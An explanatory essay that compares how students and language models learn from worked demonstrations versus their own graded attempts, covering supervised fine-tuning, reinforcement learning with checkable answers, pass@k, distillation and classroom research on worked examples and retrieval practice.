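# When learning from others' examples beats learning from one's own attempts, in students and in language models

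## Demonstrations, own attempts, and how students are compared with models

A student learning algebra can read problems that someone else has solved, or can try to solve problems and then find out whether the answers are right. Educational psychologists have compared the two methods since the 1980s. Beginners usually learn more from solved examples, advanced students often do not, and some classes do best when they fail at a problem first and then see the solution. Developers of language models face a similar choice. They can train a model on solutions that a person or another model wrote, or on the model's own attempts, graded right or wrong. How well the research on students predicts the better choice depends on how similarly students and models learn.

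### Two sources of training data

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. The pieces, called tokens, are words, parts of words or single characters. To write an answer, the program draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole answer is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. Training the model means adjusting the billions of numbers it uses to compute these probabilities.

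The first and largest stage of training, pretraining, fits the model to enormous amounts of text, mostly from the web. After this stage, the model does little besides continue text. Given the prompt "What is the capital of France?", for example, it may well continue with a question about the capital of Germany (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Post-training, which includes everything after pretraining, teaches the model to answer the question and accounts for much of the recent improvement in mathematics and programming.

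In *Large Language Model Post-Training*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) sort post-training methods by who produced the text the model learns from. Learning is off-policy if the text came from a person, a stronger model, or an earlier version of the same model, and on-policy if the current model has just produced it. In reinforcement learning, a "policy" is whatever chooses the next action, which here is the next token. The older distinction between offline and online learning instead concerns whether the data are a fixed set or keep arriving during training. In practice, people use "on-policy" more loosely. Many training runs update the model several times on one batch of attempts before sampling new ones, so even "on-policy" data are often slightly out of date.

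### Learning from a demonstration

Supervised fine-tuning, or SFT, is the standard way to learn from demonstrations. For a question x and a demonstrated solution with tokens y₁ to yₙ, training reduces the loss

loss = −( log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁) ),

where p is the probability that the model gives to each token of the solution, given the question and the part of the solution already written. The loss is small when the model would have found every token likely. The question's own tokens normally do not count.

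Suppose a question asks for the sum of all numbers x for which the absolute value of 2x − 5 is 9. A common mistake is to find x = 7 and stop. A teacher's solution might read, "Either 2x − 5 = 9, so x = 7, or 2x − 5 = −9, so x = −2. The sum is 5." Say the model gives a probability of 0.9 to most of these tokens, but only 0.05 to the "or" that opens the second case. An ordinary token then adds about 0.1 to the loss, and the "or" adds 3.0. Most of the correction comes at the point where the model would have gone wrong, even if the model has never solved such a question.

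The same loss also pulls the model towards the teacher's phrasing and layout, because the formula doesn't distinguish mathematical content from style. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of post-training, stresses that the model learns to copy the expert's path without learning why the path was good. Its further claim that an imitator can at best match the demonstrator is too strong as a general rule. Woodward, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory*, cite earlier work in which a model with 770 million parameters, trained on explanations generated by a language model, outperformed a teacher with 540 billion.

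### Learning from graded attempts

Reinforcement learning (RL) with checkable answers needs questions whose answers a program can check. For arithmetic, the program compares the model's number with the correct one, and for computer code it runs tests. Woodward and colleagues had their model write each physics result as a short Python function. The grader ran the function on several inputs and checked whether its outputs matched the reference to within a millionth.

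In the most common version, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), one round of training goes as follows:

1. The model writes a group of attempts at the same question. Woodward and colleagues used 32.
2. The grader gives each attempt a score, 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one.
3. The program subtracts the group's mean score from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. This gives each attempt its weight.
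4. Training raises the probability of every token in attempts with a positive weight and lowers it in attempts with a negative weight, with a cap on how far one update can go.

The model now makes eight attempts at the question about 2x − 5. Two find both cases and answer 5, and the other six answer 7. The mean score is 2/8 = 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each correct attempt gets a weight of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58. The eight weights add up to zero. A correct attempt gets more weight when fewer attempts are correct. Its weight would be +2.65 if it were the only correct one of the eight, and +0.38 if it were one of seven.

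All tokens in an attempt share one weight, so if a correct attempt digresses for half a page before finding the second case, training reinforces the digression too. An attempt that reached 5 through two errors that cancelled also gets the full +1.73. A competent teacher's solution has neither fault, but it is only one text and may be written in a way the model never would. It also contains no information about the wrong answer 7, whereas six of the eight attempts make that mistake and each gets a negative weight.

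If all eight attempts fail, or all eight succeed, every score equals the mean and every weight is zero. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) notes that a group with identical scores contributes nothing to the update. According to Lambert, this is why many developers first measure how often the starting model solves each problem and keep the problems it solves between 20% and 80% of the time.

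SFT and RL are closely related. Woodward and colleagues show that, leaving aside the cap and the division by the standard deviation, the RL update amounts to SFT on the model's own correct attempts plus the reverse of SFT on its wrong ones. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, write SFT as a special case of RL in which the reward is zero unless the model produces the demonstration word for word, when it is one divided by the probability of doing so. A demonstration to which the model assigns a very low probability therefore acts like a very large reward for a very rare event. The methods still differ in who wrote the text, whether mistakes affect the update, and what happens when the model cannot yet succeed.

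### Pass rate and pass@k

The pass rate p of a model on a problem is the chance that one attempt succeeds. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. For a single problem,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If each attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.25, pass@8 is about 0.90. With p = 0.01 it is about 0.08, so roughly 92 out of 100 groups of eight attempts contain no success, and the model learns nothing from them. Besides measuring test performance, pass@8 therefore gives the chance that an RL group of eight attempts will contain a success to reinforce.

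Researchers rarely know p exactly. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the formula directly in an image-labelling task, where the model's probability for the correct label is available without sampling. For written solutions, researchers have to estimate p by sampling attempts and counting the correct ones. Putting this estimate into the formula gives values that are too low on average, so researchers usually take n attempts and compute the proportion of all possible selections of k of them that include at least one correct attempt. With two correct attempts out of eight, this method gives a pass@4 of 0.79, while the formula gives 0.68.

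Published figures are averages over many problems, so they can hide differences in which problems a model solves. A model that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest has a pass@8 of 0.5. A model that solves every problem half the time has the same average pass rate but a pass@8 of more than 0.99. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) therefore reports pass@k at five values of k, from 1 to 256. Training can raise the success rate of single attempts while reducing the set of problems that the model solves at least once in 256 tries.

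### Distillation and KL divergence

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher. In its simplest form, the teacher writes solutions and the student learns from them through SFT. A richer form uses the teacher's probabilities for all possible next tokens, so the student also learns which other tokens the teacher could plausibly have produced.

Matching probabilities requires a measure of how far apart two distributions are, and the usual one is the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence:

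D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(v) · log( P(v) / Q(v) ),

summed over all the possible tokens v. It is zero when P and Q are identical. It is not symmetric, and the order matters a great deal here. Forward KL puts the teacher (or the demonstrations) first and the student second; reverse KL swaps them.

For example, at some point in a solution the teacher gives 49% to factoring, 49% to the quadratic formula and 2% to a useless step. One student gives 96% to factoring and 2% to each of the others, while a second gives a third to each. Forward KL is 1.24 for the first student and 0.32 for the second, because it penalizes neglecting anything the teacher often does. Reverse KL is 0.58 for the first and 0.68 for the second, because it penalizes doing what the teacher avoids. Forward KL therefore ranks the second student higher, even though that student takes the useless step a third of the time, while reverse KL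 favors the first, who has mastered only one method.

Lambert shows that SFT minimises the forward divergence between the demonstrations and the model. RL minimises a reverse divergence if its objective includes a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The target is then the starting model's distribution, reweighted towards answers with high scores. Many recent training runs, including that of Woodward and colleagues, leave out the penalty, so the result indicates how RL tends to behave in those runs but doesn't describe it exactly.

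On-policy distillation combines parts of both approaches. The student model writes the attempt, and the teacher model scores every token in it. In a common version, each token's weight is the logarithm of the teacher's probability minus the logarithm of the student's. If the student finds x = 7 and goes straight to "the answer is 7", a good teacher gives those words a low probability and they receive a negative weight, while the sound algebra before them does not. The method is appealing because it gives the student detailed correction at the places where its own errors lead it. *DIAL-OPD* (2026) notes that recent open models use a form in which the teacher supplies probabilities only for the tokens the student wrote, which takes much less computation than transferring the whole distribution. The method is useful for comparing models with human students because it separates who writes the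 solution from how detailed the feedback is, which SFT and RL bundle together.

### The experiment on students

In the usual experiment on students, everyone first gets a short lesson and often a pretest. The researchers then randomly assign one group to study worked examples, which are problems printed with their full solutions, often alternating with similar problems to solve. The other group solves all the problems, usually with some feedback. Both groups then take the same test, sometimes on the same day and sometimes a week or more later. Reading an example tends to be quicker than solving the problem, so researchers have to decide whether to give both groups the same number of problems or the same amount of time.

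The test usually contains some near questions, which differ from the practice problems only in their numbers, and it may also contain transfer questions, which are a different kind of problem. After practice on the absolute-value question above, an equation with other coefficients would be a near question, and a word problem about two points at a fixed distance from a third would be a transfer question.

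Researchers report the result as an effect size, d, which is the difference between the two group means divided by the standard deviation of the students' scores. Dividing by the standard deviation lets them compare studies that used different tests. If the examples group averages 14 points out of 20, the other group averages 12, and the standard deviation within each group is 4, then d = 0.5. If scores are normally distributed, the average student in the better group would outscore about 69% of the other group. A variant, g, includes a slight correction for small samples.

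Experiments on models rarely report Cohen's d. They give differences in percentage points, and the "±" beside a score is usually not a standard deviation across learners. For example, Woodward and colleagues report that RL raised accuracy on new problems of the practised type from 39.4 ± 1.8% to 54.1 ± 1.4%. Those margins come from resampling one model's attempts, so dividing the gain by them would not give a d.

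In other respects their study is a fair counterpart to the classroom experiment. They trained one copy of a 7-billion-parameter model by RL and another by SFT on a larger model's solutions, using the same set of quantum field theory problems. Both copies then took the same near and far tests. On three sets of problems from outside the training set, the RL copy gained between 5.6 and 5.9 points, while the SFT copy gained 3.3, 1.3 and 0.4. However, the starting model had been distilled from a much stronger reasoning model, so neither copy was a beginner, and the RL copy had already been trained on many demonstrations.

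Random assignment, the core of the classroom design, is less common in studies of models. *Physical regime changes expose formula misuse in large language models* (2026) randomly assigned 0, 1, 2 or 4 worked examples for SFT before an otherwise identical RL run, then tested the model on cases where a familiar formula does not hold. Of the 26 runs with examples, 16 learned the correct physics, compared with none of the 8 runs without them. Because every run included RL, the experiment does not show whether examples alone would work better than practice alone.

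### Where the comparison is loose

| Students | Language models | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Prior knowledge, from a pretest | Pass rate before training | A pass rate depends on the problem as well as the learner |
| Worked example | Demonstration | The model adjusts to every token of it |
| Solving problems with feedback | Graded own attempts | The model's feedback is often only right or wrong |
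| Delayed or transfer test | Test on unfamiliar tasks | A model does not forget through the passage of time |

The first row matters most for prediction. A pass rate of 10% may belong to a weak model on an easy problem or a strong model on a hard one, and the two cases might differ greatly under a theory about beginners and experts. The last row matches only in part. Students forget some of what they learned during days without practice, but a model loses abilities only through further training. A delayed test therefore has no counterpart for models, so the remaining things to measure are transfer and how well older skills survive.

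A student can also skim a worked example, skip a line, or stop to ask why a step is allowed. In SFT, every token of the solution enters the loss. This avoids a common problem with worked examples in classrooms, which is that some students do not really read them, but it also means the model cannot choose what to ignore or stop to question a step.

Students in experiments get far less practice than language models do in training. A student may see a dozen problems in an hour. Lambert describes a training recipe with about a million examples for SFT and around 10,000 questions for RL. He adds that SFT usually goes through its data once or twice, while RL may reuse the same questions hundreds or thousands of times. The RL run in quantum field theory, which was small by industrial standards, used about 280,000 attempts on roughly a thousand problems. An advantage that students show after a dozen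 problems could easily disappear or reverse at that scale.

The most serious gap concerns working memory, the small amount of information a person can hold and use at once. On the standard explanation, worked examples help because searching for a solution overloads working memory. *United Minds or Isolated Agents?* (2025) proposes an analogy between working memory and a model's selective attention to the limited text in front of it, and there is some evidence of load-like effects in models. In *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models*, Gupta, Liu and Zou (2026) kept problems fixed and changed only how the prompt presented them. Mixing up the order of the statements across problems cut five models' average accuracy on mathematics from 89.5% to 55.1%. But asking the models to remember three words, the manipulation closest to a classic memory load, left accuracy on mathematics unchanged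 at about 88%, though it lowered accuracy on analogies by 6.5 points.

These effects arise while a model answers a prompt, and nobody has shown a counterpart in training. There is reason to doubt that one exists in the same form, because a student searches and learns at the same time with the same limited capacity, while in RL the update is calculated separately after the model finishes its attempts. A long, confused search therefore doesn't interfere with the model's learning step, so explanations based on overload apply poorly to models. A simpler observation, that a learner who never reaches a right answer has nothing to build on, applies almost exactly, since a group of failed attempts produces an update of zero.

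## The case for demonstrations

Around 1980, many prominent educators held that students learn to solve problems by solving many of them. *Learning from Examples*, a review of research on worked examples by Atkinson, Derry and colleagues (2000), cites a mathematics education professor who said this in 1959. The psychologist John Sweller came to doubt this view, and in 1985 he and Cooper published five experiments on algebra in *The Use of Worked Examples as a Substitute for Problem Solving in Learning Algebra*. Most of the case for demonstrations in classrooms goes back to these experiments.

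The first experiment compared Year 9, Year 11 and university students. The more experienced students remembered equations better and were better at telling apart equations that look alike but need different solutions. Sweller and Cooper took this as evidence that skill in algebra depends on a large stock of schemas, memory structures that let a person recognize a familiar type of problem and recall how to solve it.

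The other four experiments tested whether worked examples build schemas faster than practice does. A typical exercise asks the student to solve an equation such as c(a + b) = f for a. One group solved such problems, while the other studied worked examples paired with similar problems to solve. Studying an example took much less time than solving a problem. Afterwards, the students who had seen examples solved similar problems faster and with fewer errors. According to notes on the paper by the researcher Andy Matuschak, the fifth experiment held study time equal, and the examples group still needed about half as long on similar test problems and made a fifth as many errors.

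The gains appeared only on problems with the same structure as the examples. Sweller and Cooper concluded that beginners' algebra rests on a few narrow schemas, and that general rules may emerge only after a lot of practice on a wider range of problems. This is a serious limitation, because teachers and model developers want learners who can do more than repeat a pattern. Later work suggests that the limitation was partly due to the narrow choice of examples. In a 1994 experiment that Atkinson and colleagues describe, Paas and Van Merriënboer had technical school students either study solutions to six geometry problems or solve the problems themselves, then tested them on problems that required new combinations of the steps. The students who studied solutions did better on this test, and varying the problems helped them more than it helped the students who practiced.

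### Why searching can get in the way of learning

In *Cognitive Load During Problem Solving*, Sweller (1988) gave the explanation that became cognitive load theory. A beginner with no schema for a problem usually falls back on means-ends analysis, which involves comparing the current state with the goal, looking for an operation that reduces the difference, and setting a subgoal whenever something blocks that operation. To solve c(a + b) = f for a, the student has to keep in mind the goal, the current form of the equation, the two symbols in the way, the permitted operations and the order in which to try them, but working memory holds only a few such items.

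A student can find the answer by this kind of search and learn very little. Sweller argues that the search uses up capacity that schema learning also needs, and that it directs attention to the wrong things. A student who is searching attends to the remaining distance from the goal, whereas a schema is knowledge of the type of problem and the moves that suit it. A worked example removes the search, so the student can notice that dividing by c and then subtracting b works for every equation of this form. There is some direct evidence for the claim about attention. Atkinson and colleagues report laboratory studies in which students who had practiced in the conventional way tended towards trial and error, while students who had seen examples first often used more efficient strategies and seemed to attend more to the structure of the problem.

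The theory also predicts that badly designed examples should fail, because they too can overload working memory. Tarmizi and Sweller (1988) gave students geometry examples that made them look back and forth between a diagram and a separate explanation. The advantage of examples disappeared, and students who had solved the problems themselves were faster on the final test. When the experimenters wrote the explanations into the diagram, the advantage returned. Ward and Sweller found the same pattern in high school physics homework.

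Kirschner, Sweller and Clark (2006), in *Why Minimal Guidance During Instruction Does Not Work*, built a general argument against discovery and inquiry teaching on this theory. But the theory does not favor examples for everyone. Atkinson and colleagues place their main value at the start of learning a skill, when students solve problems by analogy with ones they have seen, and say that fast, automatic performance needs practice. (For advanced students, examples may even do harm, an effect that researchers call expertise reversal.)

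Examples may also help in part simply because they give novices the necessary information more quickly, an explanation that doesn't depend on working memory. Salden, Koedinger and colleagues (2010) suggest this in *Accounting for Beneficial Effects of Worked Examples in Tutored Problem Solving*, which looks at studies whose comparison group solved problems with a tutor's help. Many early experiments had given the comparison group little help, so a student who got stuck might never see how the problem worked. In students, this explanation is hard to separate from the one based on working memory, but only the simpler one carries over readily to language models.

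### The pooled evidence from mathematics

*A Meta-analysis of the Worked Examples Effect on Mathematics Performance* (Barbieri, Miller-Cotto and colleagues, 2023) combined 55 studies from 43 articles, covering students from elementary school to university. Across 181 effect sizes, worked examples improved mathematics performance by an average of g = 0.48, or about half a standard deviation. The benefit appeared both when students met a topic for the first time and when they used the examples for practice.

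Two popular ways of trying to improve on a plain example were associated with smaller effects. One is to show incorrect solutions, so that students learn to recognize typical mistakes. Studies that used incorrect examples, alone or mixed with correct ones, found smaller effects than studies that used only correct ones. The other is to prompt students to explain the steps to themselves, which Atkinson and colleagues had recommended in 2000. Studies with such prompts found smaller effects than studies without them. The studies in both comparisons also differed in their students, topics and materials, so these comparisons are weaker evidence than the average effect. Researchers may, for instance, add prompts mainly when the material is hard.

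Very few people have tried to apply the worked-example principle directly to training a language model. Arif (2026) did so in *From Classroom to Context Window*, a bachelor's thesis at Leiden University, by training Pythia-410M, a very small model by current standards, to correct grammatical errors. One version learned from pairs of wrong and corrected sentences, and the other from the same pairs with a short grammatical explanation added to each. Tested without explanations, the first version averaged 31.3 over ten runs on a standard measure of correction quality, and the second only 11.7. The second scored 64.2 when it was also given explanations at test time, but these came from the correct annotations and so revealed part of the answer. The thesis shows that a model can come to depend on help that is later removed. It has little bearing on whether demonstrations beat practice, because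 both versions learned from demonstrations and neither made graded attempts.

### What a low pass rate does to reinforcement learning

Research on students therefore suggests a prediction for models: demonstrations should win where the learner rarely succeeds alone. The reason is different, and for models it's mostly arithmetic. A group without a success gives no gradient, the calculated direction in which training would change the model. The pass@k formula gives the share of groups that do contain one:

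| Pass rate | Groups of 8 with a success | Groups of 8 needed per success, on average | Groups of 64 with a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 57% | 1.8 | 99.9% |
| 0.01 | 7.7% | 13 | 47% |
| 0.001 | 0.8% | 125 | 6.2% |

At a pass rate of 0.1, more than half of the computation gives the model something to learn from. At 0.001, the model writes about a thousand attempts for each group of attempts that changes it. A demonstration of how to solve the same problem provides a gradient the first time the model reads it.

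Suppose a solution has three decisive steps and the model takes each correctly one time in ten. All three must go right, so the pass rate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001. In SFT on demonstrations, each step adds 2.3 to the loss (the negative natural logarithm of 0.1), and training improves all three at once, even though the model has almost never completed them in sequence. If a modest amount of SFT raises each step to one in two, the pass rate becomes 0.125. The share of groups of eight attempts that contain a success then rises from 0.8% to 66%, which gives reinforcement learning successes to learn from.

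The arithmetic applies to a single problem, but real training uses thousands. A model that learns from easier problems may get better at a hard one for which it has never received a gradient. Developers can also sample larger groups, or give partial credit so that failed attempts no longer all score the same. Verma's *What Broke & Why* recommends doing SFT first, then trying partial credit if the reward stays at zero. So a low pass rate alone doesn't rule out reinforcement learning, though it means that learning from that problem takes many attempts. A learner whose pass rate is low on every available problem will struggle to improve from its own attempts.

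Agents that use tools often start out in this position, because a single formatting mistake can make a whole attempt worthless. In *ACLArena*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B-Base, an 8-billion-parameter base model, on four skills in turn: mathematics, answering questions with a search engine, customer service for an online shop, and following precise instructions. To search, the model has to write a function's name and arguments in a fixed notation between special markers. If the notation is wrong, no search takes place.

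Wang and colleagues went straight to reinforcement learning for mathematics and instruction following, because the base model already had some ability in both. Training on mathematics alone raised its score on the 2026 AIME, a mathematics competition, from 6.5% to 25.8%. For the two skills that need tools, they first used SFT on filtered attempts. When they skipped this step for search, the share of correctly formatted attempts fell during training, and more and more attempts hit the length limit.

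That is worse than expected, since groups of attempts without any success should leave the model unchanged. The base model answered 13.3% of the test questions correctly before training, so there were some successes to reinforce. One possible reason for the decline is that a model can answer some questions from memory, so an attempt can be rewarded without containing a proper search. Wang and colleagues did not test this. They also don't report which model wrote the filtered attempts, so the experiment is better evidence for learning the format first than for learning it from a stronger teacher. The experiment also covers only one model.

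### DeepSeek's comparison

The best-known direct comparison of the two sources of data is in DeepSeek's January 2025 report on its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek trained one copy of a 32-billion-parameter base model, Qwen2.5-32B, with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning. It trained another copy by SFT on about 800,000 examples, about 600,000 of which were reasoning traces from its own, much larger model.

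On the 2024 AIME, with one try per problem, the copy that learned from its own attempts solved 47.0% of the problems and the copy that learned from demonstrations solved 72.6%. The scores were 40.2% and 57.2% on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, and 55.0% and 62.1% on graduate-level science questions. DeepSeek concluded that smaller models do better when they learn from a stronger model, and that training them with large-scale reinforcement learning takes enormous computing power and may still produce worse results. It added, however, that advancing beyond the current frontier may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

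These differences are large. The copy trained on demonstrations did better even though the other copy had plenty of successes to reinforce, so the prediction about rare success can't explain the result by itself. A likelier reason is the teacher, a model with 671 billion parameters that had learned to reason through reinforcement learning. The demonstrations exist only because this teacher had already explored, and the comparison leaves out the compute used to train it.

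Later work tested whether reinforcement learning could do better than it had in DeepSeek's run. An improved method called DAPO reached 50% on the same competition from the same base model, in half as many training steps. The original run had been inefficient, but the better method closed only three of the nearly 26 points between the two copies. Other developers kept the strong teacher but had the student write the text, a method called on-policy distillation. According to Verma, the Qwen team reported that this method reached a top mathematics score with roughly a tenth of the computation that reinforcement learning needed. This suggests that detailed information from a strong teacher accounts for much of the advantage, and that the student can benefit without the teacher writing the solutions.

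Wang and colleagues' experiments include a case where the teachers are no larger than the student, though this was not their main interest. They trained four experts from the same 8-billion-parameter base model, one for each skill, using reinforcement learning with or without SFT beforehand. They then used the experts' successful solutions for SFT on a fresh copy of the base model.

| Skill and test | Base model | After SFT on the experts' solutions | The expert for that skill |
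|---|---|---|---|
| Search (Natural Questions) | 13.3 | 48.2 | 49.9 |
| Mathematics (AIME 2026) | 6.5 | 20.8 | 25.8 |
| Instruction following (IF-Eval) | 46.0 | 61.6 | 86.2 |
| Customer service (τ³-Bench retail) | 3.5 | 5.9 | 33.2 |

The demonstrations passed on nearly all of the gain in search, about three quarters in mathematics, well under half in instruction following, and almost none in customer service. The comparison isn't quite even, because the new model had to learn all four skills at once and each expert only one. Customer service also made up a small part of the data; with equal shares for each skill, its score rose to 10.1, still less than a third of the expert's. Even so, the new model scored below the experts in all four skills. DeepSeek's large margin in favor of demonstrations probably depended on having a teacher far better than the student could become through its own practice.

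### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

If reinforcement learning can only make a model more reliable at what it can already do, new abilities would have to come from elsewhere, and demonstrations would be the obvious source. Yue and colleagues (2025) argued for roughly this position in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning, on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained versions solved more problems when each model had one attempt per problem, but with many attempts, often dozens or hundreds, the base models overtook them. The base models could already solve almost every problem that the trained versions could. In contrast, models distilled from a stronger teacher solved more problems than their base models even with many attempts.

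One reply is that a high pass@1024 on the AIME is weak evidence that a model can reason its way to the answer. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would find the right one at least once in 1,024 tries on 64% of problems. Wen and colleagues (2025) counted an attempt as successful only if its reasoning was also correct, and found that the trained models then kept their lead at large numbers of attempts.

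A second reply is that the training runs were too short or too narrow. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on a broad mixture of tasks, including logic puzzles. The trained model succeeded on some tasks where the starting model had failed every attempt. This is good evidence against the strongest version of Yue and colleagues' claim. However, DeepSeek had distilled the starting model from R1, so the model had already learned from a very large set of demonstrations.

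Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, argue that the dispute mixes two questions: which method a developer uses, and whether training elicits an ability or creates one. In their terms, training elicits an ability when it makes behavior within the model's practical reach more likely, and creates one when it extends that reach. They call this reach the model's accessible support, meaning the behavior it can produce with limited attempts, search and training.

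Part of their argument is mathematical. If reinforcement learning includes a penalty of strength β for moving away from the starting model, the ideal result gives an answer y the probability

q(y) = p₀(y) · exp( R(y)/β ) / Z,

where p₀ is the starting model's probability, R is the reward and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Take a problem on which the starting model succeeds 1% of the time, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. With β = 0.5, the pass rate only rises to about 7%. With β = 0.1, it rises to 99.6%. A benchmark would show the second case as a spectacular jump, yet training has only reweighted answers that the model could already give. If the starting probability were one in a billion, the same β = 0.1 would leave it at about one in 45,000, and a starting probability of zero would stay at zero.

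The formula does not strictly apply to runs without the penalty, but even there training cannot reinforce an answer that the model never writes.

Li and Liu distinguish four situations:

- The model already does the right thing fairly reliably, and demonstrations or rewards make it steadier. The choice between them then has little effect on what the model can do.
- The right behavior is rare but shows up in repeated attempts. Rewards can produce large gains, and so can SFT on attempts that a grader has selected.
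- Success requires a long chain of unlikely steps that ordinary sampling almost never completes. Training then needs search, rewards for intermediate steps, tools or some other way of generating better attempts.
- The behavior is entirely out of reach. Ordinary SFT has nothing to copy and reinforcement learning has nothing to reward until new information arrives.

Demonstrations have their clearest advantage in the third situation, because a complete solution contains all the unlikely steps. Li and Liu accept that SFT on good enough solutions can give a model behavior it would not have produced on its own. They also accept that reinforcement learning can help create abilities if something else in the process enables the model to produce new kinds of attempts.

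Their paper is an argument without experiments, and its central concept has no fixed measure. A model with a pass rate of 0.001 succeeds at least once in 98% of groups of 4,096 attempts but in fewer than 1% of groups of eight, so the skill is practically missing for someone who can make only eight attempts per problem. Whether training "created" the ability therefore depends on how many attempts are allowed. The dispute is less deep than it sounds, because both sides can agree that rewards work on successes the model produces.

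### The teacher's limits and the teacher's habits

A student can become better than its teacher, contrary to a common objection to demonstrations. A student that only copied a fixed teacher perfectly would not surpass it, but developers usually select the solutions before training. If a teacher gets 60% of problems right and a grader discards the wrong solutions, the student learns from a set in which every final answer is correct. Li and Liu note more generally that the SFT loss does not depend on where the text came from. The solutions may come from an extended search, a model with tools or several teachers, and any of these can be better than what one model produces in a single attempt.

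Wang and colleagues also observed a student overtaking its teacher, but they used on-policy distillation. The student had forgotten much of its search skill while training on customer service. It wrote its own attempts, and the teacher, an earlier version of the same model, scored them. The student ended at 48.4 on the search test, compared with 45.2 for the teacher. Students in the same project trained with SFT alone stayed below their teachers, as the table above shows. In practice, then, the teacher's ability does limit the student, though not in every case. This limit matters most for the strongest models, which have no better model to learn from, and much less for a small model that starts far below its teacher and can go on to practice.

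The worry about habits is harder to answer. A student model can pick up the teacher's phrasing, as well as mistakes that checking the final answer does not catch. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande and colleagues trained open models on answers from ChatGPT. The models impressed human raters at first, but they had mainly picked up ChatGPT's confident style. They had hardly improved on tasks that the training data covered poorly.

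Some habits pass from teacher to student without any visible trace in the text. Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, gave a teacher model a preference for owls and had it write plain sequences of numbers. A student model trained on those numbers developed the same preference. Keeping only correct answers, or even removing suspicious content, therefore does not remove everything unwanted. The effect mostly disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models, which limits the danger in cases like DeepSeek's.

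Demonstrations can damage older skills too. Wang and colleagues found that SFT typically changed the model's weights three to seven times as much as reinforcement learning did. To restore forgotten skills to the model that had gone through all four stages, they trained it with SFT on the experts' solutions. Its score on questions that need several searches rose from 25.0 to 38.0, but its score on instruction following fell from 84.8 to 53.6, even though the training data included demonstrations of instruction following.

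## The case for the learner's own attempts

A model that learns from demonstrations trains on text someone else wrote, but in use it has to continue its own. Similarly, a student who has read twenty solutions has to write their own in the exam. People who favor learning from one's own attempts expect this mismatch to hurt the learner's performance. The evidence for students comes mostly from research on memory, and the evidence for models comes from robotics and recent training experiments.

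### What students gain from recalling and producing

In a common experiment, everyone studies a text or a list of word pairs. One group then studies it again, while the other spends the same time trying to recall it. The recall group usually remembers more on a later test, which psychologists call the testing effect. Rowland (2014), in *The Effect of Testing Versus Restudy on Retention*, combined 159 comparisons of this kind and found an average advantage of g = 0.50. That is about the size of the worked-example effect in mathematics, but these studies measured memory for the material, not skill at solving problems.

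The advantage of practicing recall over rereading takes time to appear. Roediger and Karpicke (2006), in *Test-Enhanced Learning*, had students read prose passages and then either reread or recall them. Five minutes later, the students who had reread remembered 81% of the ideas, and those who had practiced recall remembered 75%. After a week, the students who had reread remembered 42%, and those who had practiced recall remembered 56%.

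The advantage of recalling material over rereading it also depends on how much students can recall. In studies without feedback, Rowland found almost no advantage (g = 0.03) when students recalled half the material or less, but an advantage of 0.56 when they recalled more than three quarters. The advantage was 0.73 in studies with feedback. Low recall without feedback probably gives no advantage because a student who fails to recall something and never sees it again has had less contact with it than a student who reread it. Feedback in these studies meant seeing the original material again, so the largest advantage came from an attempt followed by something close to a demonstration.

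A related finding is the generation effect, in which people remember a word better if they produce it from a clue, such as the opposite of "open" beginning with "cl", than if they read it. *Theories of the generation effect and the impact of generation constraint* (McCurdy, Viechtbauer and colleagues, 2020) pooled 126 articles and estimated that people remember 58% of what they generate and 48% of what they read. The benefit was larger for numbers, such as the answers to sums, and absent for meaningless strings of letters. People also remembered more when the task gave them more freedom in what to produce.

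These effects are weak evidence about language models. In people, recalling something seems to strengthen the memory. A model's weights change only in the update after it writes an answer, so the writing itself teaches it nothing. Even in people, the testing effect may not extend far into problem solving. *Retrieval practice may not benefit mathematical word-problem solving* (2023) cites several studies in which recall practice did not help students learn to solve problems, but *The Use of Retrieval Practice in the Health Professions*, a 2025 review, cites a meta-analysis that found a moderate benefit (d = 0.40) on tests of transfer.

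Without feedback, students' own attempts helped them only when they mostly succeeded. Much the same is true of language models, because reinforcement learning gives them little to learn from when they rarely succeed.

### How a copier's mistakes compound

A better argument for letting models learn from their own attempts comes from research on imitation learning, in which a machine learns a task by copying an expert. Suppose a program learns to steer a racing kart from recordings of a good driver. The driver stays near the middle of the track, so the recordings contain almost no views from the edge. When a small steering error takes the program to the edge, it makes a bigger error because it had almost no examples to learn from there.

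Ross and Bagnell put a number on this danger in 2010. Let ε be the probability that the copier chooses a different action from the expert in a situation that the expert would meet, and let T be the number of steps in the task. If each step costs at most 1, then

cost of the copier ≤ cost of the expert + T²ε.

For T = 100 and ε = 0.01, the extra cost can reach 100² × 0.01 = 100, the maximum possible cost over 100 steps. So a copier that agrees with the expert 99% of the time has no worst-case guarantee over 100 steps.

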